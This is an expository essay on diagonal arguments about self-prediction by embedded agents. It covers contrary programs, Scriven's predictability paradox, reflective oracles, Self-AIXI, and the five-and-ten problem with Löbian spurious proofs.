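# Diagonalization arguments against full self-prediction by embedded AI agents

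## A program that does the opposite of what is predicted

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People, robots and programs running on computers are all examples. A complete model of such an agent's world would have to include the agent itself and the choice it is about to make. Several arguments in logic, philosophy and computer science are meant to show that no agent can have such a model. Most are diagonal arguments, which build an object to differ from whatever a given list or procedure assigns to it. Georg Cantor used the method in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits, and Alan Turing used it in 1936 to show that there are questions about programs that no program can answer. Philosophers and computer scientists have since used it to argue against full self-prediction, in which an agent computes, before it acts, which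 action it will take or with what probability.

The claim that an agent cannot contain a complete model of itself neither implies nor follows from the claim that it cannot predict its own choice, though discussions of the subject often conflate the two. A program can store all of its own code without predicting what the code will do, and a person can be quite sure of ordering coffee tomorrow while knowing nothing about the state of their neurons. For programs, the first claim is false in one plain sense, and the second holds only in a restricted form.

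### How a program obtains its own code

A program's source code is the text of its instructions, so another program can take it as input and examine it or run it. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Turing proved that no program can do this. Dorst sketches the proof in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Suppose there were a general halting checker. A second program could then run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "halts", the second program loops forever, and if the checker outputs "never halts", the second program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

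To do this, the second program needs its own source code, but a text that quotes itself in full would seem to have to be longer than itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 removes the difficulty. In effect, it lets a programmer use the instruction "fetch my own source code" anywhere, because for every program written with that instruction there is an ordinary program that behaves the same way without it. The construction avoids storing a full copy of the program by splitting it into two parts, A and B. Part A only stores the code of B as text. Part B reads that text and works out the code of A, which is just the instruction to store that text. B then puts the code of A in front of the stored text, which gives the source code of the whole program.

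So a program can contain a complete description of itself, if the description is its code. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reports Karl Popper's 1950 argument that a physical predictor cannot describe its own describing activities. The recursion theorem does not refute this argument, because source code gives the rules a machine follows, which is much less than a live record of every state the machine passes through. The diagonal proof needs only the rules.

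### The proof

Take agents that have two actions, going left and going right. Let P be any predictor, meaning a program that reads an agent's source code and outputs "left" or "right". Now build an agent D that works as follows:

1. D obtains its own source code, by the recursion theorem.
2. D runs P on that code.
3. If P outputs "left", D goes right. If P outputs "right", D goes left.

Suppose P outputs "left" when someone runs it on D's code. D also runs P on that code, gets "left", and goes right, so P is wrong. If P outputs "right", D goes left and P is wrong again. The only other possibility is that P runs forever on D's code without output, in which case D waits at step 2 and never acts. P must therefore be wrong about D or never produce an output. If P is a predictor that always produces an output, then D always makes a choice and stops, so P fails even on an agent that is certain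 to halt.

D is a contrary program. It obtains a prediction of its own action and then does something else. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, reach the same result without the recursion theorem. Their contrary program R takes a number p as input, uses the predictor to find what program number p will do on input p, and outputs the opposite. Giving R its own number produces the contradiction. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that free will involves something extra-physical and that machines cannot simulate it, but this does not follow. Given the predictor, R is itself a short program, so a machine can do whatever defeats the predictor.

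The clause about never answering is needed for the most natural predictor, a simulator, which runs the agent's code and reports what the agent does. It is right about every agent that acts. But when D is built against the simulator, D runs the simulator on D, the simulator starts a copy of D, the copy runs the simulator on D, and so on, so neither program ever finishes. Adding a general test for endless runs can't repair the simulator, because such a test would have to solve the halting problem. For any program M, one can write an agent that first runs M and then goes left, and this agent goes left exactly when M halts.

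Altman (2026) tries to extend the result in *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, using the recursion theorem to argue that no computable family of predictors covers every level of a certain hierarchy of machines. The theorem fails as stated because each machine always halts and has finitely many inputs, so a predictor can run it on all of them. This also removes the support for Altman's further conclusion, which would settle P versus NP, an open problem about computing time.

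### Every predictor fails somewhere

The proof establishes that for every predictor there is some agent on which it fails. However, for any self-contained program like D that acts, one of the two trivial predictors "always output left" and "always output right" is correct. So no such program defeats every predictor, and the proof does not imply that all agents are unpredictable.

Those predictors are trivial, but better ones exist too. Someone who sees that P fails on D can write P′, which agrees with P except that it reverses P's output for D. P′ predicts D correctly but fails on a different agent, D′, built from P′ as D was built from P. This process can be repeated forever, but it never produces an agent that no predictor can predict. Some agents even predict themselves perfectly. For example, a program can print "left" and then go left, and the diagonal argument does not rule this out.

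Turing's halting theorem shows only that no single method predicts every deterministic system. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács mistakenly concludes from it that "no deterministic system C can ever be predicted".

### Predictions that survive being announced

D has to work out the prediction for itself. The argument is simpler if the predictor has to tell the agent its prediction. If p is the announced prediction and f(p) is the action the agent takes after hearing it, the announcement is true exactly when f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f, a prediction that remains true after the agent hears it and responds.

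If an agent does the opposite of what it hears predicted, f("left") is right and f("right") is left, where f gives the agent's action after each announcement. This f has no fixed point, so every announcement is false. If the agent obeys the prediction, f has two fixed points. The predictor is then certain to be right, but its success is rather empty because the announcement settles the action. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) gives the example of a machine asked what answer it is about to display. The machine cannot answer falsely, so no fact constrains its choice of answer. If the agent ignores predictions and always goes left, f has one fixed point, "left", and a predictor that announces "left" has found out something about the agent.

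With two actions there are four possible functions f: defiance, obedience, always left, and always right. All but defiance have a fixed point. With n actions there are nⁿ possible functions, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them have no fixed point, a share of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. That share is a quarter for two actions and 8/27 for three, and it always stays below 1/e, or about 37 percent. Most possible functions therefore have a fixed point, although Rummens and Cuypers write that solvable cases are the exception when an action depends on a prediction of it. Real agents do not draw their responses at random from this set, but defiance is still a special case, and one cannot assume that an agent is defiant merely because it hears the forecast.

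Public election forecasts have the same structure, with vote shares in place of single actions. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, discusses Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can in principle publish an exactly correct forecast even though voters react to it. If the actual share is plotted against the forecast share, both from 0 to 100 percent, and the curve has no jumps, it must somewhere meet the line on which the two shares are equal. Scriven objects that the curve may well jump at 50 percent, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 55 percent of voters favour a candidate, but 10 percent of all voters abandon her if a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50 percent then produces a share of 45 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or less produces 55 percent, so no published forecast can be correct.

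### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers know the contrary program mainly through a puzzle about determinism. If the laws of nature and the state of the world at some time fix everything that happens later, a predictor with full knowledge of both should be able to foresee any choice. Scriven argued that the predictor could not. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to falsify the predictor's forecast, has all the predictor's data, and has time to work out what they imply before choosing. If the data imply that the chooser will take a certain option, the chooser derives this too and takes another. So the data imply either something false or nothing about the choice. Scriven knew that people can always spoil a forecast they have heard, but he thought his case went further because nobody announces anything. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."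 He added that the chooser's motive is easy to program into a computer.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in this argument. The predictor must have enough computing capacity to finish its prediction, or its failure is of no interest. The chooser, or "avoider", must have enough to finish duplicating that prediction. But how much each needs depends on how much the other has, so it may be impossible for both to have enough. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor does not finish, there is no prediction for the avoider to violate. The simulator and the D that someone builds against it have the same problem, since each waits for the other to finish.

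Lewis and Richardson accept that for any possible predictor there is some possible avoider whom it cannot predict. But they point out that Scriven wanted an avoider whom no possible predictor could predict, and he gets that only with the hidden premise. Scriven could instead suppose an avoider with no limit on calculation, but they show that such an avoider, facing an equally unlimited predictor, would have to be able to calculate endlessly. They also reject the common suggestion that the predictor should work out its answer and then reverse it, because however many reversals there are, the avoider copies the final one. The same seems to hold for the program version, where D′ answers P′.

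Rummens and Cuypers avoid the question of computing capacity by changing the rules. Their predictor must write down its prediction, P, at a definite time before the action, A, and the agent whose action is being predicted sees it. The predictor succeeds if P = A. If the agent always does the opposite of what is predicted, then A = not-P, so success would require P = not-P, which is impossible however fast or well-informed the predictor is. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a forecast of which light it will flash as input and flashes the other. Nobody doubts that an engineer could build such a box in a deterministic world.

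This rule does change the order of the quantifiers, because a single box now defeats every predictor that has to feed it a forecast. Unlike D, the box is not a complete agent with a settled action. Its action depends on its input, and the function from input to action has no fixed point. A bystander can still predict the box perfectly. Rummens and Cuypers make this point with an observer outside the universe, who has what they call external predictability, as opposed to the embedded predictability available to a part of the universe. Suppose the two actions are 0 and 1, and the inside predictor, finding no solution, writes 0 on the slip by default. The box then does 1. The outside observer foresees both events and correctly predicts 1. Even the inside predictor can work out that the box will do 1, but it cannot write "1" on the slip, because then the box would do 0.

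Why should a predictor with all the relevant knowledge fail at something so simple? Dorst argues that this is not really a paradox, since a perfect predictor, a working box and the rule of announcement are logically incompatible, though he thinks an explanation of the incompatibility would still be worth having. Ismael offers two. One comes from physics: the facts that fix a future event include the total state of the world (or, in relativity, of a large enough region), and no part of the world can have all of that in advance. I­n my­ view

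 that cannot be the whole explanation, because the box is so simple that a predictor could know everything relevant about it without knowing the state of the world. Dorst makes a similar point about predictors with imprecise measurements, which could still foresee the behaviour of a box with generous tolerances. Ismael's other explanation fits the case better. The prediction is itself one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor has to predict what it will predict, and as soon as it has done so it has reason to change its answer. If the predictor keeps the forecast hidden, this interference disappears.

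Victor Gijsbers disagrees with Rummens and Cuypers about the source of the paradox. In a 2023 article, which Takács summarizes at length, he bases it on Turing's halting theorem and holds that neither the announcement nor the predictor's place inside the universe is essential. If the outside observer reaches its forecast by some algorithm, and an agent in the universe can run that algorithm, then the agent can find the forecast and act against it. Rummens and Cuypers had considered such an agent, observed that its action would have to be the negation of itself, and concluded that no agent can defy an outside observer. But as the simulator shows, an observer that has to compute its forecast by running the agent fails to produce one, so the agent has no forecast to defy. Gijsbers is right that moving the predictor outside the universe does not help if its method stays the same. However, his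 argument, like the proof about D, supplies a different agent for each method.

### The sealed envelope

Most predictors do not have to reveal their predictions. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects that arguments from self-reference cannot rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob. Alice can seal her prediction in an envelope that Bob opens after he has acted. She can also send him a cryptographic commitment, a locked message that she cannot alter later and that he cannot read until she releases the key. Either way, Bob learns afterwards that she had predicted his action. The encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction* instead suggests putting the predictor in a dungeon or on another planet, with no time to get word to the person deciding.

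Sealing the envelope is not quite enough to stop Scriven's chooser. If Bob has Alice's data and method, and can finish her calculation before he acts, he can work out what she wrote without opening the envelope. Aaronson's reply therefore also depends on Alice having somewhat more computing power than Bob, the kind of inequality Lewis and Richardson had in mind. If she has that advantage and the necessary information about Bob, the diagonal argument does not rule out her predicting what he will do.

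The reply has much less force when Alice and Bob are the same system. Takács imagines a man, Peter, who reads a forecast of his own decision off a monitor. Reading it changes the state of his brain, so the forecast, which was based on the earlier state, may be out of date. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision. But a change in his brain need not change what he does. Rummens and Cuypers mention someone who learns of a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow and sees no good reason not to. He helps, so the prediction is true. Peter fails to predict his decision only if his response to the forecast has no fixed point, or if he cannot find one that exists.

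The diagonal argument still applies to an agent that defies its own forecasts and does not randomize. Such an agent cannot have access to a correct forecast when it chooses. Other agents cannot foresee their actions by running all of their own code, because that code includes the part that does the foreseeing, and the simulation would never end, as with D and the simulator. They need a shortcut, such as a proof about their code or a rule of thumb about their habits. A designer could also have one component forecast the action and store the result where the choosing component cannot read it until after the choice. Such a forecast can be correct if the forecasting component finishes in time, but the agent cannot use it to decide what to do.

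## An agent whose model of the world must include itself

A contrary program is unusual and has to be built on purpose, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that any agent inside the world it reasons about will have trouble modelling that world. Their survey illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and the action she chooses is one more fact about it.

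Alexei resembles AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every world that a program could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so none of the worlds it considers contains an AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory that explains Emmy as well as AIXI explains Alexei. This is difficult because Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside her, and having the model can change the world.

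### The size argument

Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." Emmy is part of her environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of her. The model of Emmy would have to be as big as she is, yet it is only a part of her.

A self-model that takes up only part of an agent's memory can't be a live record of everything that memory could hold. Suppose a robot has n bits of memory and keeps its self-model in m of them, where m is less than n. The whole memory has 2ⁿ possible states and the self-model has only 2ᵐ, so some different states of the memory must share the same state of the model. With 10 bits in total and 8 for the model, each model state corresponds on average to four memory states, and the model doesn't record which of them the robot is in.

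One reader of the online version objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle represent the whole perfectly. The reply was that this works only for infinite sets. For example, the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, but pairing every whole number n with the even number 2n leaves nothing out. No part of a finite memory matches the whole in this way. The reply is right, so the size argument depends on the agent's memory being finite as well as on the agent being inside the world.

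The count also assumes that the robot could be in any of its 2ⁿ states. If most of them never occur, a much shorter record may be enough. Source code is an extreme example. The recursion theorem shows that a program can contain all of its own code. If the program is deterministic, its code, starting state and inputs determine every later state, though it still has to compute those states.

Demski and Garrabrant concede this later in the survey, where they write that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. They add that this is not what Bayesians usually mean by knowing something. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence, knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

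*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that can run any program, and the embedded agent as one of the programs it is running. Such an environment can also simulate itself. An agent with the correct laws, the correct starting state and unlimited memory could therefore compute the history of its own world, including its own part in it. But a step-by-step simulation needs at least one real step for every simulated step, so it can never overtake the world it is simulating, and the agent would only learn what it did long ago.

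The size argument therefore rules out a complete live record, at least for an agent with finite memory that could be in any of its states. It has little bearing on self-prediction, because a prediction of whether the agent will go left or right is only one bit of information, which any agent can store.

### A map that its readers falsify

Demski and Garrabrant introduce their argument from self-reference with the example of a mapmaker who must accurately draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Because the map is in the world, different maps lead to different roads. An accurate map would be a fixed point of the builders' response, meaning they would respond to it by building the route it shows. These builders always choose a different route, so no map can be accurate, even if the mapmaker has more paper.

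Demski and Garrabrant write that such paradoxes make it "in a certain sense impossible" for an agent's world-model to reflect the world accurately. This is too strong as a general claim, since an accurate map is possible when the builders follow it or ignore it. Elsewhere in the survey, Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who go along with predictions have a different problem, because a predictor can control them by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce.

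Contrary builders are less unusual than they sound, since anyone trying to win a game may act like one. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the example of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. Starting from tails leads to the same problem, so no pair of choices is compatible with both players predicting correctly. If they try to predict by running each other's code, neither ever finishes.

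More powerful machines have the same problem. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. A machine with one can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict other machines that have one. That would take a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle could not in general predict one another either.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting the players randomize. If both play heads with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. However, the theory treats players as a special kind of object and assumes that each knows the others' strategies. Emmy would have to work out the other player's strategy by reasoning about that player as one more part of her world.

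### Reflective oracles

Demski and Garrabrant cite a repair from Fallenstein and colleagues called the reflective oracle. It is an idealized source of answers about the output probabilities of machines that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p between 0 and 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

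- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle must answer no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can satisfy all these rules at once. This is surprising because the rules apply even to machines that consult the oracle about themselves and then do the opposite. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) works through such a case. A machine T can output A or B. It obtains its own source code and queries the oracle about whether x, the probability that T outputs A, is greater than 1/2. T outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no.

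1. Suppose x is greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer yes, so T always outputs B and x is 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose x is less than 1/2. The oracle must answer no, so T always outputs A and x is 1, again a contradiction.
3. That leaves x = 1/2, where the oracle may randomize. If it answers yes with probability r, T outputs A with probability 1 − r. This equals 1/2 only if r is 1/2.

So every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin flip. T is the contrary program with the oracle in place of the predictor, but now the prediction is correct, because T outputs A half the time.

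The election forecast discussed earlier had no fixed point because the voters' response jumped at 50 percent, and T's response jumps too. On a graph of the resulting probability of A against the probability implied by the oracle's answers, the line stays at 1 until 1/2 and then drops to 0. The oracle can randomize at exactly 1/2, which fills in the drop with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal where both probabilities are 1/2. The oracle needs this freedom because if T could determine whether x was exactly 1/2, it could output B in that case as well, and no value of x would be consistent. A machine can use repeated queries to estimate its own probability as closely as it likes, but it can never determine the exact value with certainty.

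For machines that may run forever, Wyeth and colleagues let the oracle divide the missing probability between the possible outputs. If a machine outputs A with probability 0.3, outputs B with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle may treat the probability of A as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle therefore does not have to solve the halting problem. Its answer about a machine that never stops is arbitrary, so the answer does not reveal that the machine never stops.

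An agent can also use the oracle to choose an action. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent that gets $20 (utility 1) for action 0 and $15 (utility 0.75) for action 1. The agent describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of the two actions. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Here it is 0.375, so the oracle answers that it is not above 1/2, and the agent takes action 0. The method still works if the outcome depends on other agents that are consulting the oracle about this one, because no agent has to run another's code. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this type always play a Nash equilibrium against each other. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

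### Agents that learn to predict themselves

These agents know how their world works from the start, whereas Emmy has to learn it. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, and theorems about such learners usually assume that the truth is on the list. Some guarantees hold without that assumption. Suppose a forecaster loses −log₂ q points whenever an event it gave probability q occurs. Then if a learner gives a hypothesis a prior of 1/1024, its total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's total loss by more than 10 points. But if every hypothesis is false, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated.

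When the world contains other learners, or the learner itself, it is hard to include the truth in the learner's list of hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The learner's behaviour depends on its list, so adding that behaviour to the list may change the behaviour. AIXI has this problem because its list contains only computable worlds. Wyeth and colleagues solve it by listing every strategy that a machine with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. They prove that, for every reasonable choice of prior, the best strategy for a learner with this list is also on the list.

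The diagonal argument still partly applies here. If we number the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, we can define a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about which action Mₜ is more likely to take and then takes the other. No deterministic strategy on the list matches this one at every step. But this strategy is also on the list, as some machine Mₖ. At step k it queries the oracle about itself and, like T, has to take each action with probability 1/2.

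In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that relies on self-prediction. AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI also has a self-model, made up of hypotheses about its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Before each move, it considers every available action, assumes that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It then updates the self-model on what it did. The chosen action's expected reward is at least as high as that of the action the self-model predicted, so the self-model may learn from slightly better behaviour each time. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

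Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that its own policy was among its hypotheses, and they left finding a suitable class of policies to future work. Wyeth and colleagues found one using reflective oracles. In one of their theorems only the policies use the oracle, and in another the environments use it too. In both cases the class contains a version of Self-AIXI that may randomize.

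The proof that Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI also requires, roughly, that the agent's self-model not become a much worse guide to good actions when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds apart from some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues left the question open and noted that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

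Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have since disproved the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a prior favouring simple programs for which Self-AIXI never approaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The same is true of any such agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, even if the truth is among its hypotheses. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, had independently pointed to Self-AIXI's failure but did not prove it rigorously. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid the problem.

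Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, but the agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose combine the two. Each of their hypotheses is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's actions can then be evidence about everything else. If it is about to cooperate with a near-copy of itself, for instance, it has reason to expect the copy to cooperate too. With a suitable oracle, the true program is among the hypotheses, and the agent's predictions of its actions and observations converge to the true probabilities.

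These predictions are accurate for the history that occurs but may be quite wrong about actions the agent never takes, so an agent can predict itself well and still choose badly. For example, it may wrongly believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and never find out because it never departs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with the wrong beliefs, any deterministic policy can look optimal to the agent following it.

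### The price of the repair

A reflective oracle gives an agent correct probabilities for its own actions, but these may not tell it which action it will take. T learns only that A and B are equally likely. Most agents could predict themselves better than T can. The agent that prefers $20 to $15 takes action 0 with probability 1, and it can use the oracle to confirm this to any degree short of complete certainty. The uncertainty is serious only for agents that act against their predictions or are indifferent between actions, as the players of Matching Pennies are in equilibrium.

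No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Wyeth and colleagues explain that some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right values. But there is no general way to tell how close the latest approximation is. Limit computability is a weak property that even the halting problem has. A program can run any other program, output "never halts" while that program is running, and switch to "halts" if it stops. The output is eventually right in every case, but someone who reads "never halts" can't know whether it will change.

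The agents also need unlimited computation. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a major limitation, since such agents, like AIXI, still know all the consequences of their beliefs. One of their readers replied that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is embedded in an important sense, and that its unlimited resources are a separate issue. This seems right to me about self-reference, but Emmy also has limited memory and time, which the oracle doesn't address. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation of their agents will probably lack a true hypothesis, and they do not know how much of the benefit would remain.

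Finally, agents that predict one another have to share the same oracle, because the rules often allow several. A machine that makes the same query as T but outputs A on yes and B on no could consistently output A with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right, so drivers who consult different oracles may crash, even though both oracles satisfy the rules. Meulemans and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a kind of "precomputed consistency", because its answers already contain the fixed point that the agents would otherwise have to find.

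Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that predicts itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment would not need to consult the oracle.

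## An agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to introduce the difficulties of embedded decision-making, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it takes the $5 because it knows too much about its own choice. Unlike the contrary program, this agent predicts its own action correctly, but it reasons incorrectly about the action it does not take.

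### Dividing by zero

A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each result, given that the agent takes the action. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 bill is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that it takes the bill. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10 bill, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot compare the two bills. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take.

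A real agent may never be completely certain what it will do, because its hardware could fail. This makes the division possible, but the result may still be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the better of its options only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it took that option, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a large sum to have itself reset. Suppose the better option is the $10 bill and a reset costs $7. Taking the $10 then appears to be worth only $3, so the agent takes the $5. Its mistake is to treat the damage as an effect of taking the $10, when the damage is the only thing it thinks could cause that choice.

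### A valid proof of a bad choice

Demski and Garrabrant's main example is an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. In the following programs, A is the agent's action, U is the payoff, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.

```
Universe:
    if A = 10, pay 10
    if A = 5, pay 5

Agent:
    spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form
        "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
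    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the $5
    otherwise, take the $10
```

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's. If the agent's proof search is long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of this part of the survey, Demski recalls that something like this agent was once a serious proposal.

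This happens partly because logicians count "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. If the agent takes the $5, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true because A is not 10.

The other ingredient is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a suitable formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By the theorem, if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P is true", then S proves P. In symbols, with □ for "S proves", this is □(□P → P) → □P. S can therefore prove "if P is provable in S, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves.

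*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the theorem from self-referring sentences and three rules. Roughly, the rules are that S can combine its proofs, that when S proves a statement it also proves that the statement is provable, and that S can prove it has this second property. The paper proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem, but the agents discussed here use ordinary arithmetic, where the theorem holds.

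Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose S proves P.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5 and the universe pays 5. The first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if S proves P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so S can carry it out.
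6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. It is valid, but its statement about the $10 is true only because the agent does not take the $10. More thinking will not help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake to find. In the terms used earlier, "the agent will take the $5" is a fixed point.

Eigil Rischel, a reader of the online version, asked why the same argument doesn't also show that the agent takes the $10. It doesn't because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and the $10 only if it finds none. If the search has no time limit, showing that the agent takes the $10 would require S to prove that some statement has no proof, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

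### Knowing the order of the search

Step 2 assumes that if a proof exists, the agent will find it. A common objection is that the agent could not prove this about itself. For the agent above, S only has to prove that the search is long enough, and an unlimited search finds any proof that exists. The objection is stronger against an agent that treats the bills alike and acts on whichever proofs it finds first.

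Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines such an agent. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates an action by what would follow if the agent's algorithm produced it.) He writes out the Löbian argument and marks two steps that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds the proof". These steps require the agent to know something about its search order. For example, it may need to know that it would find a proof that the $10 bill yields 0 before any proof that it yields something else. He notes that the steps cannot always be valid, because the agent could then prove in the same way that it takes the $10, which is a contradiction.

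The objection holds for some agents, but Benson-Tilsen shows that it fails for an agent that knows its own search order. His agent has an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and asks the oracle whether arithmetic proves that the action yields that payoff. It records the first payoff for which the answer is yes, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If there is a tie, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff in each list.

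Suppose the agent first tries 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. It records 5 for the $5 bill because this payoff follows from the universe's code. Now suppose arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the $10. Then arithmetic also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", so the agent records 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5. Thus, if arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

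If the agent instead tries the value 10 first for the $10 bill, the oracle immediately answers yes. The agent records values of 5 and 10 for the two bills and takes the $10. These steps can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves which bill the agent will take, and the agent still chooses well. An agent therefore doesn't fail just because its own proof system can predict its choice.

However, this search order works only for these payoffs. If the $5 bill were a collector's item worth $20, the same lists would make the agent take the $10. If the agent found a proof that it leaves the collector's item, it would record 5 for that bill and 10 for the other, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof again exists.

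Another idea is to search for short proofs first, since the honest proofs about the two bills are very short. But Slepnev (2012) points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this can fail in a more complicated universe. If the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, an honest proof about the $10 has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and may be much shorter.

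### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes a repair that uses an idea of Vladimir Nesov's. The agent has an oracle for what S proves, and works as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves the action yields.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

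The first step, the chicken rule, makes the agent a contrary program towards its own proof system S, because the agent would do whatever S proved it would not do. Like the predictor of the contrary program D, S must either give a wrong answer or fail to answer. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it never proves that the agent will reject an action, since the agent would then take that action and make the statement false. The agent therefore never acts on the first step, but having that step in its code changes what S can prove about it.

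This removes the spurious proofs. Suppose S proved that taking the $10 yields 0. From the universe's code, S also proves that taking the $10 yields 10. The payoff can't be both, so S proves that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take it, which would make S unsound. If S is sound, only the true payoffs remain, and the agent takes the $10.

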